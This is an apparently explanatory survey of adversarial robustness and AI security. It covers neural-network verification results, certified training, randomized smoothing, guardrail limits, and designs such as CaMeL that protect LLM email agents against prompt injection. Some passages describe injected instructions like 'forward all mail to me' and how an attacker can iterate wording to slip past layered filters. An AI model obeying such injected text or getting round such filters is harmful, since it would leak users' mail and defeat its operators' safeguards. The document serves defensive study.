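Worst-case complexity results are a poor guide to how long verification takes in practice. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Examining its linear pieces one by one could take on the order of 50^30 (about 10^51) steps, yet the best programs finish within two minutes.

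### From aircraft to images

The ACAS Xu networks were the field's first realistic test. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, three programs settled every check within the 116 seconds allowed for each. Better algorithms account for much of this progress. A deliberately simple entry, which ran a PGD attack and then one linear relaxation without branching, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

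The competition has also grown, from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent, which suggests that a lack of good software won't limit verification for long.

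The following results for α,β-CROWN come from the 2026 competition. It ran on a single graphics processor with 24 GB of memory.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per check | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
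| German road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The people who proposed the tests selected the images, so these counts aren't certified accuracies. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, for example, they removed images that a basic method could already verify. The table shows that size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The program settled every check on a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those checks allowed changes to just one pixel. It left 77 of 200 checks undecided on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply computed values by one another, which makes tight linear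 bounds harder to find.

The road-sign result is discouraging for the classifier discussed earlier. No program proved robustness in any of the 45 checks, which allowed changes of 1 to 15 steps per pixel value. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, so the main problem was the networks rather than the verifier. The sample is small, with three images for each of three networks.

A verifier could in principle cover stickers as well, because it accepts any region that an engineer can describe with bounds on the inputs. The engineer would let the pixels under the sticker take any value and hold the others fixed. A 6-by-6-pixel sticker can sit in 625 places on a 30-by-30-pixel image, and each place needs its own check. Checking them all is feasible for a few images, but the result covers only stickers of that size and shape, under the conditions in those images.

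The sentence classifiers are the competition's closest match to the email assistant. Their developers used a language model to turn each sentence and many reworded versions of it into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these lists and asked whether a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new wording may fall outside the box. The proposers suggest using such verified classifiers as filters for larger systems.

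Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen programs in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. A wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a correct one earns, but the organisers can penalise a false proof only if they know of a counterexample.

On the transformer test, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This could reflect a real advance or a bug in ACT. The test's proposers had mostly removed images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the test may therefore fail to expose a faulty verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an auditor would do well to run two independently written verifiers.

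### Certified training

On ordinary networks, interval bounds become looser with every layer and are soon too loose to prove anything. Certified training finds parameters for which even these crude bounds are tight enough to prove robustness. For each training image, the developer computes the lowest margin that the bounds permit and includes the resulting loss in the training objective.

Training on interval bounds alone restricts the network severely. The networks in the competition's certified-training test therefore use a weighted average:

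loss = (1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss under interval bounds)

With α at 0 this is adversarial training, and with α at 1 it is pure interval training. The attack underestimates the worst-case loss and the interval bounds overestimate it, so a suitable α gives a loss between the two. After training, a complete verifier does the proofs, using much tighter bounds than those in the loss.

The best of these networks reached the certified accuracies given earlier for CIFAR-10. Making the network wider lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 from 35.49% to 34.60%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the wide network had a clean accuracy of 41.89% and a certified accuracy of 28.35%, with a budget of only 1/255. The verifier again had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

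The main drawback is lower clean accuracy. At 8/255, the certified network classifies 57.19% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the leading adversarially trained network. Verification is also slow. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 checks on these networks, though the organisers had deliberately included many hard ones. Ladner and colleagues warn that better certified training will have limited practical value if the proofs take too long.

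### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another way to obtain proofs is to limit how sensitive the network can be. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d. Suppose the class scores of a network have a known constant L in the ℓ2 norm. The prediction then can't change within the radius

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

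The factor √2 allows for the worst case, where a change lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest at the same time. A single run of the network gives both scores, so the certificate takes almost no extra time. A car could compute one for every camera frame, whereas complete verification is too slow for that.

The constant has to be accurate, because overestimating it shrinks the certified radius. In the small network above, moving each input by at most t changes the margin by at most 2t. The margin at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.3, which gives a radius of 0.3/2 = 0.15, exactly where robustness ends. Multiplying the layers' constants is a quicker way to bound the sensitivity. Each layer can double a change, which gives a factor of 4 and a radius of only 0.075. In a deep network, this overestimate can grow until the certified radius is too small to be useful.

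Developers avoid the problem by building every layer with a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, describe three ways to keep it at 1:

- The developer can add a penalty to the loss for matrices that stretch or shrink vectors. This brings the constant close to 1 but doesn't fix it there.
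- The developer can compute the weights from other, unrestricted numbers with a formula that always yields an allowed matrix. Most research uses this approach.
- The developer can change the training algorithm so that every update leads from one allowed matrix to another.

Training also has to reward large margins, because a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 but tiny margins has tiny certified radii. Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect with a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but this fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

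More training data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set adds about 5%, so a gain of 20% would take sixteen times as much data. Developers have used image generators to produce some of this extra data, with gains of up to 8 points.

Language models are harder to certify because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another. There is no fixed limit on how much the output can change relative to a change in the input, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Researchers have designed replacements for these layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of image networks. For text classifiers of other designs, a version of the method certifies robustness to a number of character or word edits. This would do little for the email assistant, because an attacker who can write a whole email isn't limited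 to a few edits.

These certificates also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers used formal methods to examine a published certifier and found errors that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for a larger share of the digits. One general cause is that a common algorithm approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. If it stops early, its estimate is too small and every certified radius is too large.

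### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's interior, so it works with networks of any size and design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. If the network chooses the winning class with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

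R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

To see why, consider an attacker who shifts the input by a distance d. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The attacker benefits most if the winning class occupies the points that the shift makes relatively rarest, which are those lying furthest back, opposite to the direction of the shift. In the worst case, the border between the winning class and all others is therefore a flat surface at right angles to the shift. Measured along the shift, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. For a share p of the copies to lie on the winning side, the border must be at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input. After the shift, the share on the winning side is

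Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Any other network with the same p does at least as well.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A shift of 0.5 would leave the winning class with at least 61% of the vote. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the image harder to recognize, so p falls. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the underlying network on noisy images.

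Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate is statistical. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how many of them fall into that class.
3. From the count, compute a value that the true p exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

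If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the cautious estimate of p is about 0.897, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. Each input has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate, so a company that processes 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates.

Certifying a large radius takes very many samples. If all 100 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.75. If all 100,000 agree, it is about 1.9, so a thousand times as much computing multiplies the radius by only about 2.5.

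In 2019, one certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on a consumer graphics card. Newer hardware and running the copies in parallel can shorten that time, but the number of runs stays the same. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker who can't force a wrong answer may still force abstentions by moving the vote close to a tie. For a car, frequent abstentions at a stop sign could be nearly as bad as errors.

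Smoothing was the first certified defence to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. The smoothed classifiers of 2019 had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unattacked images. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12%. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on the 0–255 scale, and an image at the usual resolution has about 150,000 values. The guarantee applies to the ℓ2 norm, and converting it to another norm can weaken it greatly.

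Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds are closely related. Brau and colleagues point out that, for any underlying network, the quantity Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore gives any classifier a known Lipschitz constant, but requires thousands of runs for each input.

### Stable but wrong

A certificate establishes that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this gap makes certificates a weak basis for security. They prove that a wrong answer can be certified as easily as a right one, and that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every input to the same class with a probability of 0.75. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify each of its answers to a radius of about 0.34, although most of them could be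 wrong.

This does no harm in published tests, because certified accuracy counts only answers that are both certified and correct. A deployed system has no correct labels to compare its answers with. It certifies its answer for the image it receives, which someone may already have altered.

Even then, a certificate can be informative. Suppose a smoothed road-sign classifier certifies an incoming image to a radius of 0.64, and the attacker could have altered the image by at most 0.5. The unaltered image lies within the certified radius, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the attack didn't cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker limited in this way.

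Their objection applies fully when the attacker has no such limit. The 6-by-6 sticker covers 108 colour values, and changing each by half its range moves the image by about 5.2 in the ℓ2 norm, eight times the certified radius. The system could then issue a valid certificate for an answer that the sticker caused.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples can't be and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access, which is easy to do. They also expect the word "guarantee" to create false confidence and lead companies to neglect other protections. This is plausible, but they argue from how researchers present certificates and give no example of a company that made this mistake.

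They also accept that a limited guarantee still improves security, but they think overconfidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. Whether it does depends on how people use the certificate. A developer who reports a certified accuracy of 66.04% against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value has ruled out a defined set of attacks on about two thirds of the test images, and no later discovery can reverse this if the software is correct. But advertising the same network as "certified robust" misleads the customer. An auditor can prevent most of this confusion by requiring every such claim to state the budget, the norm and the share of correct answers.

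### Local and global robustness

Most verification concerns local robustness, meaning that the model's answer stays the same for all inputs within a distance ε of one particular input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that this definition is flawed, that the usual experiments are misguided, and that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile".

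One of their examples is a classifier with a single input, trained on five points. The points 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 belong to class 1. Trained with standard software, the classifier switches classes at about 0.695 and classifies all five points correctly. With ε = 0.1, it is locally robust at every point except 0.7, which is only about 0.005 from the switch. A test on the other four points would have found no weakness. Local results cover only the inputs tested, and a deployed system will receive others.

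If inputs vary continuously, no useful classifier can solve this problem through global robustness, which requires the answer to stay the same within ε of every possible input. An input in one class can be changed into an input in another through a series of steps smaller than ε, and the answer has to change at some step.

The criticism is right about the limits of a test set, but "futile" is too strong. Certified accuracy on a representative sample is an estimate for future inputs, just as clean accuracy is. Lipschitz-bounded networks and smoothing can also certify each new input, so their guarantees don't depend on the choice of test points. A classifier can even be globally robust if it is allowed to abstain. Some Lipschitz-bounded networks do this with an extra "don't know" class that covers a strip along every border between classes, wide enough that no change of size ε can move an input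 from one real class to another.

Izza and Marques-Silva also observe that tools based on automated reasoning usually treat every point in the region as a possible input. Most of the altered images that a verifier considers will never come from a camera, so a network can fail a check because of inputs that don't occur in practice. This doesn't weaken a successful proof, which covers more inputs than necessary.

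The ACAS Xu checks largely avoid the problem of choosing test points. Their properties cover whole regions of flight situations, and because the networks have only five inputs, an engineer can describe these regions in physical terms, such as every approach from the left within a certain distance. The engineer still has to decide which properties to check. The competition uses ten, but checks six of them on only one of the 45 networks.

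## Secure the system around the model

Adversarial training and verification both aim to stop attackers from fooling the model. Other researchers assume that someone will eventually fool it, so they recommend limiting what a fooled model can do, watching for attacks and repairing the system quickly. They also argue that attackers take the easiest route to their goal, which is seldom the one that robustness research covers.

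### The easiest route

Most research on defences assumes an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and couldn't find a convincing one. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past automatic copyright detection, but their viewers will accept a cropped picture. Malware authors can rewrite a whole program as long as it still does its job. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

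In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Their phishing-detector study, described earlier, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation.

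A taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also describes attacks on ID.me, a face-verification service that several US states used for unemployment claims. It reports that ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others presented deepfakes or pictures and videos of someone else. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The attackers seem to have chosen methods that were easy for them to use. Even deepfakes, which involve advanced technology, can be made with software that anyone can download.

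Researchers rarely measure how much money or time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave a cost in money. Most papers count queries to the model instead, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing.

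### What a few known cases can show

These cases show that simple methods work against deployed systems, so a developer who prepares only for optimised changes to pixels is unprepared for attacks that really happen. But the cases don't show how rare optimised attacks are, because of how the cases were discovered.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra et al., 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind sorts pages. It blocks a page if it is confident that the page imitates a known brand, treats the page as harmless if its confidence is low, and sends only the pages in between to a human analyst. A page that fooled the detector completely, as a skilled attacker would intend, would therefore never reach the queue from which such samples come. Analysts who inspect pages by eye may also miss changes too small to see.

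Reading 100 out of 4,600 as an attack rate of 2% would also be a mistake. Even the number of uncertain pages is unclear, since the research team's own slides give 9,000 for July 2022. The ID.me figure counts only attempts that the company noticed. Apruzzese's team is more cautious in its slides than in its paper's title, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

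The cases are also several years old, and attacks that use optimisation may become easy too as language models take over the programming. For now, the evidence supports defending against crude attacks first. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) goes further and argues that companies can manage the risk without robust models. It reviews supposedly real-world attacks and discounts many of them, for example because researchers carried them out and criminals would have no obvious motive to do the same.

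### Raising the attacker's costs

Apruzzese and colleagues assume that any attack will succeed if the attacker has enough resources, so a defence only has to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. Their example is Facebook's spam detection. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of variants to see which get through. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system responds after a delay and takes several layers into account, so spammers get little feedback. A spammer has to get past every layer, although the layers may share weaknesses.

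People can also serve as a layer of defense, but an unreliable one. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 participants a mix of web pages, including phishing pages that a commercial detector had failed to block, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Participants easily recognized the clumsy phishing pages, but the best ones deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts.

### Designs for the email assistant

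This approach suits the email assistant well because the assistant can act only through tools, which ordinary software controls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent (a language model that uses tools) has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

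| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | The content of those calls, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
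| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | The values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action that the model chose before the deletion |

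All six give up some generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models.

For an email assistant, the simplest safeguard is to ask the user to confirm every message. This is a small burden on a desktop computer but a larger one on a voice-operated smartwatch. Tired users may approve anything, and even attentive users can miss data hidden in a message. The designs that fix the plan in advance lose little usefulness on most requests, because what the assistant should do seldom depends on strangers' mail. The plan does need some flexibility. To tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, for example, the assistant has to look up who they are before it knows how many emails to send.

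### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison, who had proposed the dual-LLM pattern two years earlier, welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after what he considered "alarmingly little progress" on the problem.

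Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts in detail. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a group discussion and tell him that the meeting is at three. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but none of the messages, writes a short program. The program reads the discussion, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text.
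2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the discussion with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts the address. The interpreter stores the address and carries over the label.
4. Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy. This is a small function that looks at the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

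If a stranger has written "forward all mail to me" in the discussion, the privileged model never reads it, and the program has no step that forwards mail. The worst the instruction can do is make the quarantined model return a wrong address. A policy that denies any recipient taken from untrusted text would stop this, but it would also block the user's legitimate request unless the user can approve the address by hand.

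The resulting guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add an action that the program doesn't already contain. Unlike a certificate for an image classifier, this guarantee has no perturbation budget. It covers every text a stranger could write, because it doesn't depend on a model recognizing the text as malicious. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also treats the model as a black box, so a company that can't retrain its assistant or access the model's interior can still use it.

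The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker's email from putting false information into a summary. The policies are also limited. Each one checks a single tool call, so it can't express a rule like the one Nikolaou and colleagues give as an example, where a security team wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a finite set of states and verifies such rules before anything runs. This is formal verification applied to a short program instead of a network with millions of parameters. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

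### The tasks lost

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original result almost no attacks succeeded and performance on the tasks was comparable. But *AutoDojo* (2026) later found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by about 25 to 40 percentage points for three smaller models. Attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time with CaMeL, while more than half of the standard attacks succeeded against two of these models when they had no defence.

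In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may be due more to the attacks in the test than to the model.

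Most of the lost tasks fail because the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search result calls for one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches it planned. Stronger models anticipate more, which probably explains why they lose fewer tasks. Some requests will remain impossible however capable the model is. If the user says "do whatever my manager asks in this email", the email contains the list of actions, and CaMeL is designed to prevent an email's contents from determining what the agent does.

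Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, because they had to allow for cookie banners and failed clicks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

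Researchers have also found ways around CaMeL, mainly in multi-agent systems and in agents that work from the screen. For multi-agent systems, Peters-Gill and colleagues developed a version that tracks untrusted data as it passes between agents. No attack in their test succeeded against it, but it lowered the score on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

A company can use such figures to decide whether the protection is worthwhile. An assistant that fails at an extra fifth of its tasks is annoying, but the user can do those tasks by hand. That seems an acceptable loss if the assistant handles confidential mail and would otherwise follow instructions from strangers.

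### Can any set of guardrails be complete?

Many companies rely on guardrails instead, meaning rules, filters and monitors that try to recognize forbidden prompts and block them. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST and led its taxonomy of attacks, and the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules always leaves some truths unproved. It runs as follows:

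1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Anyone can add harmless text to a forbidden prompt and get a longer one, so no forbidden prompt is the longest.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs the prompt x". There are only finitely many programs that short, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
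3. Take any checker that verifies proofs. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
4. This search program is short. Only the number n in it grows, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is much shorter than n bits.
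5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of fewer than n bits would have output a prompt that no such program can output. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompt will get past any policy. The five steps are sound for a checker that never confirms a falsehood, but they don't establish that conclusion. They show that the checker can't confirm some truths about the length of computer programs, whereas a guardrail only has to decide whether to block a prompt. A filter that rejects everything, or accepts only ten approved questions, withstands every attack, though few people would find either useful.

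The conclusion also depends on the premise that no fixed rules can separate harmful from harmless requests while still allowing people to use language freely. Vassilev supports this with examples of ambiguity, such as a question about how people break bank encryption, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. The premise is plausible, and the record of broken defences supports it, but it hasn't been proved.

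The argument is weaker for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. Vassilev's proof for this case has two branches, and in one of them the statement the checker fails to confirm is false. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect guardrail. The obstacle is practical, because the Earth doesn't have the resources to test every possible prompt, as Vassilev notes.

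The argument also doesn't undermine designs such as CaMeL. An injected instruction may well fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and control-flow integrity doesn't depend on telling good text from bad. In its June 2026 announcement of the proof, NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that some prompt can potentially defeat any defensive infrastructure around an AI system, but this claim is too broad.

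### Finding the hole

Even if every useful guardrail has a hole, an attacker still has to find it. Any encryption key can be guessed in principle, but a random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing is impractical. Vassilev stresses that the proof doesn't show attackers how to write a successful prompt. But it also doesn't let defenders calculate how long the search would take, as they can for a key, so they have to measure that by trying to break the guardrail.

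Vassilev's advice is to keep trying, and NIST describes a three-part approach. Red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, constantly search for new adversarial prompts. Developers update the guardrails against each one found. The organisation also prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

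Whether this works depends on how much the attacker stands to gain. A prompt that works on one company's assistant may work on thousands of others, which would justify a long search for one. An update may stop a known prompt but miss a rewording. Repair also protects only later victims, so it suits spam and phishing, where each attack does limited harm and the defender sees many of them. It is much less suited to protecting a confidential archive, because a single leak may do all the damage. In that case it makes more sense to deny the assistant access to the archive, or the ability to send anything out.

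### When the output is the decision

The main objection to relying on safeguards outside the model is that in some systems they have little to restrict. A developer can remove an email assistant's permission to send mail, but a road-sign classifier has no permissions to remove, and if it misses a stop sign, the car may drive on.

Gilmer and colleagues reply that a car has to cope with missing or misleading signs anyway. The wind blows signs over, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Even a perfect classifier can't recognize a sign that isn't there, so the car needs other ways to stay safe. It can check a map, use a sign it detected a moment ago, or slow down when it detects crossing traffic. Gilmer's team also doubts the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

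This reply is convincing for a permanent stop sign at a mapped junction. It is weaker for a temporary speed limit at roadworks, which may not be on any map. The additional checks also rely on sensors and models that an attacker might fool. The car also cannot simply stop whenever it is uncertain, because an attacker could then make it brake on a motorway. By contrast, an email assistant can wait for its user when it is uncertain.

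Foerster and colleagues met the same difficulty with computer-use agents. A policy can check a command to send an email, since the command includes the recipient and the text. But the effect of a command to click at a certain position depends on what is on the screen there, so a policy can't check it from the command alone. The decision effectively depends on how the agent perceives the screen. The team compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, or asked a second model, but accepted that these checks reduce the risk without giving a guarantee.

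How much the surrounding system can help depends largely on how much time and independent information are available to check the model's output. After a face match, a benefits office can hold a payment for a few days while staff check the claim. A car has only a few seconds to check its model's output, perhaps against a map. There is also little time to check the collision-avoidance networks, and restricting their outputs wouldn't make them safe because each of their five advisories is wrong in some situation. In such cases the model itself has to withstand much of the attack.

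## Use several techniques together: the argument and its assumptions

Since every technique described so far misses some attacks, it is natural to use several at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls defence in depth the oldest principle in the field but complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". One difficulty is that people use the same name for three separate arguments:

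- **Coverage:** different techniques stop different attacks.
- **Redundancy:** several techniques guard against the same attack, so one can fail without harm.
- **Evidence:** different kinds of evidence, such as tests and proofs, support the same claim about safety.

### Coverage

Suppose half the attacks on a road-sign classifier alter the camera's image and half put stickers on the sign. One technique stops 90% of the image attacks and none of the sticker attacks, and another does the reverse. Either technique alone stops 45% of all attacks, and together they stop 90%.

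This is a large gain, and it doesn't require the two techniques to fail independently. But 10% of attacks still succeed, because only one technique works against each attack, so the two 10% miss rates can't be multiplied to get 1%.

Coverage also helps little if an easy route of attack stays open. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one undefended route, and that certificates based on the usual norms are unlikely to cover a rotated image. Attackers can also combine routes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that two safeguards for language models complemented each other, but that a staged attack defeated every defence they tested.

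### Redundancy and multiplication

Suppose the email assistant has two filters that look for injected instructions, and each misses 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100. If the second misses 10% of those, 10 attacks get through, or 1%. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one filter doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other.

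If the second filter instead misses 60% of the attacks that the first misses, 60 attacks (6%) get through. Its overall miss rate is still 10% if it misses only 40 of the 900 attacks that the first filter catches. An evaluator who tests the filters separately would therefore report 10% for each in both cases, although six times as many attacks succeed in this one.

The possible error from assuming that failures are independent grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together. They also compare seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm and tentatively conclude that these techniques share many of the conditions under which they fail.

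They also conclude that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. In the email example, 3% of attacks would get past both filters if the second missed 30% independently of the first, compared with 6% if the second missed 10% overall but 60% of those the first missed.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

Miss rates are measured on a fixed collection of attacks, but an adaptive attacker discards every attempt that a filter catches and keeps looking for inputs that both filters miss. Independence between the filters' misses on the original collection is therefore weak evidence of independence on the inputs that this search finds.

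Even independent filters give limited protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past both, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

An attacker who can test the filters separately may need far fewer attempts. Getting past one filter takes about ten attempts on average. The attacker can find a wording that passes the first filter, keep the part that works, and vary the rest until the message also passes the second. If the changes don't interfere with each other, this takes about 20 attempts, not the 100 we get by multiplying. Hiding each layer's verdict makes this harder, which is one advantage of the delayed responses in Facebook's spam detection.

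### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the problem of independence long before anyone combined defences for neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method relies on the versions rarely giving the same wrong answer for the same input.

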